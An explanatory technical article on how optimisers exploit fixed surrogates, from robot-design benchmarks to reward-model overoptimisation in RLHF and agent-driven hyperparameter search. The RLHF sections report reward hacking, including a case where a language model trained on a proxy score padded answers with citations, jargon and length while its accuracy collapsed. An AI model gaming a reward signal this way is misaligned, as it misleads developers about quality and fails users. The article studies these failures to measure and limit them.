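Suppose engineers have built a walking robot and three variants with legs 1, 2 and 3 cm longer. The variants walk 3.6, 6.4 and 8.4 cm per second faster than the original. If x is the extra leg length in cm, the parabola 4x − 0.4x² passes through all four points. It peaks at 5 cm, where it predicts a gain of 10.0 cm per second.

Now suppose that lengthening the legs by more than 3 cm makes the robot unstable and reduces its speed by 2(x − 3)². None of the four robots shows this effect. The true optimum is at 3.33 cm, with a gain of 8.67.

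Gradient ascent improves a design by moving it repeatedly in the direction in which the surrogate's prediction rises:

x_new = x + η · (slope of the surrogate at x)

With a step size η of 0.25 and the best existing robot as the starting point, the search goes as follows.

| Steps | Extra leg length (cm) | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 8.40 | 8.40 |
| 1 | 3.40 | 8.98 | 8.66 |
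| 2 | 3.72 | 9.34 | 8.31 |
| 5 | 4.34 | 9.83 | 6.21 |
| 10 | 4.79 | 9.98 | 3.61 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 |

The robot improves only at the first step, although its predicted performance improves at every step. Testing a single robot with 5 cm of extra leg would reveal the problem. Refitting the parabola to all five results would move its peak to about 2.8 cm, and the engineers could still fall back on the 3 cm robot. Without a test, they would commit to a design with only a quarter of the gain they already had.

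Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, found the same pattern with neural network surrogates. Plain gradient ascent could reach good designs if someone chose the right number of steps by hand, but further steps soon made the designs worse. The problem is more serious in high-dimensional spaces, where the valid designs may form a thin region that most directions lead out of. Kim and colleagues call this kind of proxy exploitation "objective hacking", after reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

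### Lowering predictions where the search would go

Conservative Objective Models (COMs) change how the surrogate is fitted, so that plain gradient ascent becomes safer. Training minimises

α · (mean of f̂ over adversarial inputs − mean of f̂ over the data) + ½ · mean of (f̂(x) − y)² over the data

where f̂ is the surrogate and y the measured score. The last term is ordinary regression. The adversarial inputs in the first term come from a rehearsal of the search: training takes designs from the dataset, runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, and lowers the predictions wherever the designs end up. That alone would also drag down predictions for known designs, so the middle term raises the predictions on the data. The constant α sets how much caution counts against accuracy.

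In the robot example, all four starting points lead to 5 cm, where the parabola predicts 10.0. Its mean prediction on the data is 4.6, so the gap in brackets is 5.4. The regression term is zero. For simplicity, this calculation keeps the adversarial input at 5 cm, although the real method recomputes it as the surrogate changes. With α = 0.03, the best parabola predicts only 6.1 at 5 cm and peaks at 3.36 cm, where it predicts a gain of 8.0. The actual gain there is 8.7, almost the best possible.

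The result is sensitive to α. With α = 0.05, the peak falls to 2.90 cm and the gain to 8.2, slightly less than the best existing robot's. With α = 0.02, the peak is at 3.71 cm and the gain is 8.3. Only values between about 0.021 and 0.045 improve on the 3 cm robot, and the engineers cannot determine this from their four measurements.

Trabucco and colleagues set a limit τ on the gap in brackets and let training adjust α to keep the gap within it, so they don't have to choose α by hand. They standardise the scores first, which lets them use the same two limits across many tasks, 0.5 for continuous designs and 2.0 for discrete ones. They report that larger values of τ made the search more stable, which is puzzling because a looser limit should make the surrogate's predictions less conservative.

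They also prove that, if α is large enough, the surrogate's average prediction for the designs that gradient ascent reaches is no higher than their average true value. The proof assumes that the true function has a bounded slope and that the network behaves like a very wide one. Since the guarantee covers only the average, the surrogate can still overestimate the value of a particular design. The guarantee also covers only as many gradient steps as were used in training, so the final search uses the same 50 steps.

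### Smoothness, and staying near the data

Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021), in *RoMA*, attribute the false peaks to the jaggedness of neural networks, whose predictions can jump after a tiny change in the input. Their method trains the surrogate on designs with added random noise, and requires it to fit well even under the worst small change to its weights. This makes it smooth around the data, but the search soon moves elsewhere. So before each step of gradient ascent, the method also adjusts the weights, within a small neighbourhood of their trained values, to minimise

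‖slope of f̂ at x‖ + α · (new prediction at x − previous prediction at x)²

The first term flattens the surrogate around the current design x, and the second keeps the prediction there from drifting. The search then uses the adjusted surrogate to take its next step.

Smoothing should remove narrow peaks that exist only because the network is jagged. It would not help with the robot, because the parabola is already smooth and the true function bends sharply. Trabucco and colleagues raise a similar objection to smoothness as a remedy.

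Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, leave the surrogate as it is and restrict the search instead. They train a second network, the source critic c, to give high values to designs from the dataset and low values to the search's proposals. A cap on the critic's slope keeps these values comparable to distances. The search then has to

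maximise f̂(z) subject to (mean of c over the data) − c(z) ≤ 0

so a proposal z must look at least as typical of the dataset as the average design in it. In practice the method turns the constraint into a penalty with a weight λ. With λ = 0 it is plain optimisation of the surrogate, and with a very large λ it mostly imitates the data. For each of 200 candidate weights, the method estimates the lowest value the penalised objective can reach. It then picks the weight for which this value is highest, a standard way of solving constrained problems, and repeats the choice as the search goes on.

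The constraint can be very strict if applied literally. For proposals at 5 cm, the critic that best separates them from the four robots, with a slope of at most 1, is c(x) = −x. Its mean over the data is −1.5, so the constraint allows at most 1.5 cm of extra leg, which gives a gain of 5.1. This limit would exclude the best robot in the dataset. The critic retrains as the proposals move, so the actual method may not settle at this limit, but the example shows that staying near the data can rule out the best designs, which are often at its edge.

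### Results on Design-Bench

The usual test for these methods is Design-Bench, a set of tasks published by the four researchers who developed COMs. The Ant and D'Kitty tasks are to choose the body measurements of simulated four-legged robots, with 60 and 56 parameters respectively. The Superconductor task is to find a material, described by 86 numbers, with a high critical temperature. The TF-Bind-8 and TF-Bind-10 tasks are to find short DNA sequences that bind strongly to a protein.

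*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 methods on these five tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score is the true value of the best one. Scores are scaled so that 0 and 1 are the worst and best values in the full dataset, including the part that Design-Bench withholds. The figures are averages over eight runs.

| Task | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent | COMs | RoMA | Source critic |
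|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.916 | 0.430 | 0.038 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.719 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.460 | 0.494 | 0.374 |
| TF-Bind-8 | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.665 | 0.926 |
| TF-Bind-10 | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.553 | 0.619 |

On both robot tasks, gradient ascent produced a design worse than the best one it started with, while COMs produced a better one. On the other three tasks, gradient ascent did at least as well as COMs, though the differences on the DNA tasks are well within the spread between runs. COMs had an average rank of 10.3 out of 25, and gradient ascent had 12.0.

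The tasks themselves probably explain much of this. There are 65,536 possible DNA sequences of length eight, and the dataset contains about half of them. Every sequence also has a measured value, so a search cannot leave the valid region. For Superconductor, the "true" value comes from a random forest fitted to experimental data. A forest's predictions level off far from the data, so they cannot collapse the way a physics simulator's scores do when a robot falls over. The number of dimensions alone does not explain the failures, since Superconductor has more dimensions than either robot task.

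In Qian and colleagues' comparison, RoMA and the source critic ranked below plain gradient ascent, at 20.1 and 21.1. Qian and colleagues took the RoMA scores from an earlier paper and ran the source-critic method themselves, in its version with Bayesian optimisation. Their own method ranked first, at 3.1. Both of the lower-ranked methods had done better in the papers that introduced them. Yu and colleagues reported that RoMA had the best result on four of six tasks. Yao and colleagues, using a different selection of tasks, reported an average rank of 3.8 for the source critic when each method could test only its top proposal, ahead of 5.5 for the runner-up. The exact order of methods is weak evidence of which is better, because each group found its own method best.

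Taking the best of 128 proposals also hides a round of testing, because somebody has to measure all 128 to find the best. That is reasonable for DNA sequences, which a laboratory can test in batches, but it is a poor guide for a lab that will train one large model. Trabucco and colleagues also reported the median proposal, and by that measure COMs did worse than the best design in the data on Ant (0.519 against 0.565) and Superconductor (0.386 against 0.399). For a fifth kind of design, the 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a hopping robot, the median score was 0.375 and the best existing design scored 1.0. A developer with a single attempt would often have done better to reuse the best existing design.

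### What fixed data can teach

Whether a more accurate surrogate would solve the problem depends on where it is accurate. The standard notion of learnability, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, requires that a reasonable number of samples is very likely to yield a surrogate with small average error over the designs in the sample distribution. The average error can be small even when the surrogate is wrong around the optimum, because few samples fall there.

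Qian and colleagues review proofs by Balkanski and Singer that a function can be easy to predict from samples but hard to minimise from them. One proof concerns convex functions with values between 0 and 1. Some classes of these functions are PAC learnable and easy to minimise with queries, yet no algorithm that sees only a reasonable number of samples can guarantee to come meaningfully closer than 0.5 to the minimum. The location of the minimum depends on how the input dimensions divide into groups, and the samples almost never reveal the part of that division needed to find it, even though they suffice to predict nearly every value.

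Qian and colleagues therefore propose a condition that depends on the optimiser. The surrogate has to be accurate only at the points the optimiser visits while it runs on the surrogate. For gradient descent on a convex function, suppose that the surrogate's gradient is never off by more than ζ along the path. Then after T steps the average of the visited points is within

(G + ζ) · D / √T + ζ · D

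of the minimum, where D is the diameter of the search space and G bounds the true gradient. With D = 1, G = 10 and ζ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.20 after 10,000 steps. More steps shrink the first part towards zero but leave the 0.1 from the surrogate's error.

Small errors can also accumulate when an algorithm compares predicted values. Suppose a developer chooses ten data sources one at a time, always adding the one with the largest predicted benefit, and each source helps less the more the developer already has. With exact values, this greedy method guarantees at least 65% of the best possible benefit. Qian and colleagues' theorem implies that the guarantee drops to 59% if every prediction is within 1% of the true value, and to 30% if predictions are only within 10%.

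These theorems give sufficient conditions, but a developer with fixed data cannot check whether they hold, because the search path leads to designs that nobody has measured. In the robot example, the parabola is flat at 5 cm while the true slope is −8, and only a measurement beyond 3 cm could have revealed the mismatch. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their method joins existing designs into artificial search paths and trains a generative model on those paths, and they describe the theory as motivation for the method, not proof of it.

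### Surrogate benchmarks for tuning methods

Researchers also use fixed surrogates to compare hyperparameter search methods. A fair comparison takes thousands of training runs, so they often train a large set of configurations once, fit a predictor to the results, and have every search method query the predictor instead of training anything. Queries to such a surrogate benchmark return results immediately and take almost no compute. HPOBench, a collection that Kim and colleagues list as a hyperparameter benchmark, uses a table of finished runs for some queries and a fitted surrogate for others.

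A search method run on a surrogate benchmark optimises against a predictor that gets no new data. The score for each configuration includes the predictor's errors, and no real run ever corrects them. Falkner and colleagues, who introduced BOHB, warn that the predictor's optimum may not be the optimum of the real problem. A method can therefore win by finding a configuration that the predictor scores too highly. Superconductor has the same weakness because its scores also come from a fitted forest.

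The bias may also favor some methods over others. A search that uses a random forest as its surrogate could have an advantage on a benchmark that is also a random forest, because both divide the space in the same way. A predictor that always returns the same score for the same configuration leaves out the random variation from seeds and validation samples, so overtuning to that variation cannot occur. A table of finished training runs avoids the predictor's errors, but it works only for a space small enough to cover with such runs.

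These objections matter less for comparing methods on average than for judging the best-scoring configuration. If the predictor is accurate over most of the space, it can show that one method reaches good regions sooner than another. But the final configurations are subject to the optimiser's curse: because they were selected for high predicted performance, their predictions tend to be too optimistic. Training models with those configurations would show how well they actually perform, and would take far fewer runs than the benchmark saved.

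Developers face the same choice when they tune with small models and then train a large one. Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using the available runs to build an informative dataset, then making the final decision with offline methods. The runs can cover the space of configurations more evenly than that of robots or proteins, because configurations usually have few dimensions and known limits. As with the mixture of pure books, a small run at the proposed configuration can also reveal a false peak before the large run.

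## Tuning reinforcement learning against a learned reward model

A small run exposes a false peak only if something more reliable than the predictor measures the result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for making language models more helpful, developers usually measure a run by a score that is itself a prediction. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on these comparisons to predict which response a person would prefer. They then train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

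A reward model gives each response y a number r(y), and training fits these numbers so that

probability that a person prefers y to y′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

A response that scores one point higher than another should therefore win 73% of comparisons.

The reward model judges responses, whereas a surrogate in the sense used so far predicts the results of untried configurations. The reward model's average score is the proxy metric, and human judgement is the target objective. Even a surrogate that predicted the average score perfectly would lead the search towards whatever the reward model overrates. The reward model also usually gets no new comparisons during a run, so the policy can exploit its errors as a search exploits those of a fixed surrogate.

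### Three settings that control the pressure

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective for RLHF:

maximise (mean reward-model score) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the model it started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses y that the policy writes. It is zero if training has not changed the model. If training made every response the policy now writes 7.4 times as likely as before, the divergence would be about 2, since the natural log of 7.4 is about 2.

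A smaller penalty coefficient β or a longer training run lets the policy move further from its starting point. The third setting is n in best-of-n sampling, which needs no training. This method draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score.

For best-of-n the KL divergence has an exact formula. Rank all possible responses by reward-model score, and let u be the rank of the chosen response, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. All n draws rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the chosen rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, while a single draw has density 1. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹). Since log u averages −1/n for the chosen response,

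KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

### Why a sweep picks the overoptimised run

Suppose a developer tries several values of β and ranks the finished policies by reward-model score. The policy that solves the objective exactly has probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Its mean score rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of the score across its responses. Variance is never negative, so reducing β never lowers the mean score. In best-of-n, drawing more responses never lowers the expected maximum score. Longer training usually raises the score as well, though real runs are less regular.

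Ranking settings this way tends to select the smallest penalty, the longest run and the largest n in the search range. The result depends on where the developer set the limits of that range and is weak evidence of which policy people would prefer. If true quality peaks within those limits, the selected settings will be past the peak. More prompts or seeds would not fix this, because the objective itself is misspecified.

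### The gold-model experiment

To find the peak, researchers need to measure the true quality of responses at many points during optimisation, which would take a very large number of human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by replacing human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised policies against them and measured the results with the gold model.

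The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the small reward model kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000. They note that the reinforcement-learning form probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

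The shrinkage formula for noisy scores cannot explain the fall. It implies that true quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly, as long as the noise is normal or tightly bounded rather than heavy-tailed. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, because the policy moves to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward models got larger, so larger ones withstood more optimisation.

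In an invented example of the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is d(1 − 0.25d). Gao and colleagues found that the small models' scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, so for simplicity the proxy score here equals d.

| n | KL divergence | Proxy score (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
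| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

Ranking these values of n by proxy score would select n = 10,000, which has a slightly lower gold score than n = 10 and needs a thousand times as many samples. The gold score declines slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In this example, it would not return to zero until n reached about 24 million.

The gold model is still a model, and Gao and colleagues point out that their setup misses a further source of error. The labels people give can differ from what they actually want, for example when a response only appears to be good.

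### What the KL penalty buys

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty during reinforcement learning. A stronger penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would, but did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. It did raise the proxy score at a given divergence. Even a sweep that compared proxy scores at equal KL divergence would therefore favor the penalized runs, although their gold scores were no better.

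The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance but may require more training steps to reach that distance. Gao and colleagues measured a larger gap between proxy and gold score under the penalty, though they warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Neither finding necessarily carries over to other setups.

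KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. In best-of-n it grows with log n, while in reinforcement learning without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so a limit taken from a best-of-n experiment would stop training too early. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached the higher gold peak. KL divergence was a better measure within a single method. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

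Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also describes these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. A correction for response length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

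### How far the preference data reach

More comparisons make a better reward model, which should allow more optimisation against it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and above that number, more data helped. Training for four epochs instead of one on the same data made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as much data improved it substantially. They found no clean law for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

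Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the gain itself. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K,

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of the budget and the logarithm of the amount of data limits the gain. If p is 1 and the budget is ample, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the bound by only 24%. The recommended budget grows with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify 2.3 more units of KL divergence, or about ten times as many draws in best-of-n. Developers can't measure p directly, so they can use this rule to decide how fast to raise the budget but not where to start.

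In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the trained reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gold gain at the best n (up to 8,192) grew as the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Growth with log M explained 99.0%, so the ten data points cannot distinguish it from the square-root form. For the larger reward models, the square-root form had a small but statistically significant advantage.

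The formula levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves fall, because the proof that such gains are achievable uses an ideal reward model. This model scores each response by its expected true reward given all the comparisons. Its scores are already shrunk towards the average by the right amount, so more optimisation cannot lower the expected true reward. With a trained network, more optimisation can lower it. Aouad and colleagues also chose n with the gold model, so their results show what a developer could gain by knowing exactly where to stop.

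### One peak, with a condition

If true quality has only one peak, finding it takes few measurements. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem about methods that draw several responses and select among them by score. According to the theorem, as a setting θ increases the pressure toward high scores, the average true reward either is monotonic or has exactly one interior extremum. When the average rises and then falls, the paper calls its peak the hacking threshold.

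The theorem assumes that raising θ always shifts probability towards higher-ranked responses, in the sense that the ratio of the new density to the old one increases with rank. The derivative of the log density with respect to θ must also increase with rank, and the true reward must be bounded. Best-of-n meets the first two conditions, since the ratio for n₂ > n₁ is proportional to uⁿ²⁻ⁿ¹ and the derivative is 1/n + log u. At the threshold the effect of a slightly larger n is zero:

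∫ r_true(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u from 0 to 1

Suppose the true reward of a response at rank u is u − u¹⁰⁰. The true reward then rises with the reward model's ranking up to about the 95th percentile and falls to zero at the top. The average true reward under best-of-n is 99n / ((n + 1)(n + 100)), which peaks at 0.82 when n = 10. At n = 100 it falls to 0.49, the same as for a single draw, and at n = 1,000 it is 0.09.

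As stated, however, the theorem is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the reward model's ranking and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.30 for n = 1, 0.39 for n = 2, 0.03 for n = 25 and 0.63 for n = 1,000. This curve turns twice even though every condition of the theorem holds. The proof uses Samuel Karlin's result about how often the average of a fixed function can change sign, but the function in the proof changes with θ. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the true reward, plotted against the reward model's ranking, turns at most once. A reward model with a single flaw, such as a bias toward length, may well satisfy this condition, but one with different flaws at different score levels may not.

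HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues derive from the theorem, requires a sample of responses with both reward-model scores and true scores. The true scores can come from a stronger reward model or a language model acting as judge. HedgeTune converts the reward-model scores to ranks and solves the equation for the best setting. Average true reward can change direction more than once as n increases, so plotting it for every n is safer than solving for one root, and it can be plotted from the same sample. The sample must also include responses far enough into the upper tail of reward-model scores. Best-of-1,000 typically selects a response from the top 0.1%, and a sample of 500 responses will usually contain none that high.

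The exact solution of the RLHF objective belongs to a family that meets the theorem's conditions. However, the theorem does not describe actual reinforcement-learning runs, because training can change a policy in many ways unrelated to the reward.

### A flat true reward that hid a collapse

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on legal questions with reinforcement learning and tracked both the proxy reward and the true reward. The model was trained on the proxy, a hand-written score used in place of a learned reward model. This score gave points for citations, legal jargon and length, but none for the right answer. The true reward was +1 for a correct yes or no, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

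Over 476 steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell from 50% to 7.2%. Most of that drop came from missing answers, because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and the score kept rewarding length beyond the 256-token limit. Sahoo and Shenk therefore cannot tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer or whether the limit cut the answer off.

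The true reward stayed nearly flat because it scores a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and a missing answer as 0. Before training, 50% of responses were right and 40% were wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% were wrong, for an average of about 0.035. A developer who watched only this average would have seen a small decline while the model became nearly useless. If missing answers had counted as wrong, the average would have fallen from 0 to about −0.86.

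Sahoo and Shenk also computed a running correlation between the two rewards over a window of recent responses. It stayed near zero during training and ended at −0.020. The proxy score ignores correctness, so it had little connection with correctness from the start, although they interpret the result as the proxy diverging from correctness. The correlation could have shown early in the run that the score was unsuitable, but not when the damage occurred. It also becomes less informative as fewer responses contain answers, because the true reward is then almost always zero.

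Accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, when the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. Training logs often average the divergence per token, so this figure may not be comparable with Gao and colleagues', but a developer who copied their KL limits without checking this would not have stopped the run. The study covers one model and one random seed, and a hand-written score may fail faster than a learned reward model, which would at least have some connection with correctness at the start.

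### Choosing settings with an independent judge

A direct test would tune the same system twice, once by reward-model score and once by an independent judge, and compare the results on a third measure. None of these studies does that. The nearest is an experiment by Khalaf and colleagues with soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and selects one with probability proportional to exp(λ·r), where r is the reward-model score. For a given n, that score is highest when λ is infinite, which is ordinary best-of-n, so a search ranked by the score would choose ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues made the scores misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. When n was about 50 or more, the λ chosen by true reward gave a true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. This gain is a best case, because they used the same true reward to choose λ and to measure the result, and the flaw in the scores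 was artificial.

Published sweeps vary the KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried six coefficients from 0 to 0.2 and settled on 0.01 for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 0.1 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A gold reward model evaluated the finished policies. The tenfold difference suggests that a coefficient tuned on one model is a poor default for another.

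Without a gold model, developers can compare checkpoints with each other. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained policies against a reward model that agreed with 83% of held-out preferences. GPT-4o then judged pairs of responses from different checkpoints, and the researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A cheaper option, described in the RLHF textbook, is to split the preference data in half and train one reward model for optimisation and another for testing. The second model catches errors peculiar to the first half of the data, but it will share any bias found throughout the labels, such as a general preference for long answers.

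*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) distinguishes ranking whole systems from choosing among responses to the same prompt. A judge can be reliable for one and not the other. If it gives high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones, its scores will correlate well with true quality overall, even if it picks at random among the answers to any single prompt. High overall agreement therefore does not justify using the judge for best-of-n. To choose between two values of β, the developer compares average scores on the same prompts, so the difficulty of the prompts cancels out. The judge's averages then need to put the policies in the right order.

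When a judge's score is used to select hyperparameters, that score becomes the sweep's proxy metric. The sweep optimises against the judge far less than reinforcement learning optimises against the reward model, but the winning score is still subject to the optimiser's curse. Because it was selected for being the highest, it tends to overstate how good the chosen settings are.

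## Language-model agents that tune training code

The searches described so far choose values for settings that developers listed in advance, but an agent built on a language model can rewrite the training program itself. The best-known example is autoresearch, an open-source project from 2026 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It gives a coding agent a read-only file for the data and the evaluation, a training script of about 630 lines, and written instructions. The agent then works in a loop without supervision.

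1. Edit the training script.
2. Use it to train a small language model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. Log the validation bits per byte.
4. Keep the edit if the score improved, and otherwise restore the previous version.

According to Ferreira and colleagues, an agent reached about 0.978 bits per byte this way in fewer than 100 trials. The loop has no surrogate. The language model proposes each edit based on the script, the results so far, and its prior knowledge of machine learning.

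### What a five-minute run measures

The target objective is presumably a training recipe that also works for longer runs and larger models. The loop measures this only indirectly, because it trains a small model for short runs and compares every edit on a single validation set. Each edit also gets only one run, so it can be kept or rejected by chance.

The time limit rewards speed as well as good learning. In one of the searches that Ferreira and colleagues examined, a new best configuration used a batch of 131,072 tokens, a quarter of the default, and short-range attention in every layer. Cutting the batch size to a quarter gives four times as many weight updates for the same amount of text, which helps when training stops after five minutes. A long run has plenty of updates, and larger batches often work better there because their gradients are less noisy.

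The loop keeps any edit that sets a record, so lucky results accumulate. If scores from repeated runs of the same script have a standard deviation of 0.001 bits per byte and the agent tries 100 edits that have no effect, on average about four will set a new record and stay in the script, and the recorded score will improve by about 0.0025. Overtuning can occur in the same way, when an edit that makes the model slightly worse sets a record by chance.

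### Nine methods on the same task

Ferreira and colleagues used Karpathy's task as the benchmark when they found that the tree-structured Parzen estimator performed much better than random search. They compared nine methods in all, with 24 hours and three seeds for each. Most of the methods chose values for the 14 hyperparameters. CMA-ES, a classical method, draws configurations from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes it towards the ones that scored well. LLAMBO uses a language model as the surrogate that predicts scores. One agent rewrote the training script freely, while another could only set the 14 values.

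Centaur, the researchers' own method, combines CMA-ES with a language model. On 30% of trials, the model receives the current CMA-ES distribution, the five best configurations and the last 20 results. It can then replace the configuration that CMA-ES proposes, and nearly always does. CMA-ES is updated with every result, including those from the model's proposals.

The table gives the best validation bits per byte (lower is better), as the mean and standard deviation over three searches. Qwen is Qwen3.5-27B and Opus is Claude Opus 4.6.

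| Method | Bits per byte | Crashed trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Opus | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent with Opus | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent with Qwen | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO with Qwen | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
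| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, with Qwen | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that editing code narrows the gap to the classical methods but doesn't close it. With Opus, the remaining gap to the Parzen estimator is 0.0002, with a standard error of about 0.0019, so the two are tied. Centaur with Opus leads the Parzen estimator by 0.0029, a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive with three searches each. The three CMA-ES searches ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829, so a study with one search per method could have ranked CMA-ES near the top or behind both code-editing agents.

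A test that varied how often Centaur consulted the model also indicates how large the noise is. With Qwen, Centaur scored 0.9748 when the model handled 20% of trials, 0.9763 at 30% and 0.9746 at 50% (lower is better). There is no obvious reason for 30% to be worse than both 20% and 50%, so differences of this size are probably chance. The score of 0.9902 at 80% is far too much worse to be explained by chance. The model's proposals were also no more likely to succeed than those of CMA-ES. In the search that the researchers analysed in detail, the model's proposals made up 32% of trials and 25% of new incumbents. They may still have helped indirectly by giving CMA-ES better data.

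All these figures come from the validation set that guided the searches, so the winning scores are subject to the optimiser's curse. Retraining each winner with new seeds and scoring it on other text would show how much of the lead is real. The 24 hours also exclude the time language models spend on their proposals, which favours the methods that use these models.

Every trial trained a small model for five minutes, so the comparison cannot show whether the gains carry over to longer runs or larger models. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one task and call for more benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that short and long training often rank configurations differently, which is a reason for caution, although their experiments used simulated robots.

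*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) describes a project in which two agents ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in validation scores. It also explained 75% on a second collision dataset, but a different pretrained vision model performed best there, so the winning configuration did not transfer. Li attributes most of the project's overall improvement to fixing four software bugs, so a rising score does not necessarily reflect good search.

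### A surrogate that the agent can query

Ferreira and colleagues found that small and medium-sized language models keep poor track of past trials. LLAMBO received a record of every earlier crash, but its trials still crashed almost as often as those of random search. To address this problem, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent called Sara a separate surrogate in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*. The software package lenz fits Gaussian processes to the results and answers Sara's queries.

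Before each expensive run, Sara can query lenz for a promising configuration, the predicted score and uncertainty of a given configuration, or an estimate of how much each setting matters. These queries use no training runs. Sara can also narrow the search range or switch the acquisition function, and can run the configuration with the highest acquisition value, adjust it or choose another. If the surrogate proposes a learning rate of 0.05 because it has no data near that value, an agent with prior knowledge that such rates usually make training diverge can cap the range at 0.01 and query again.

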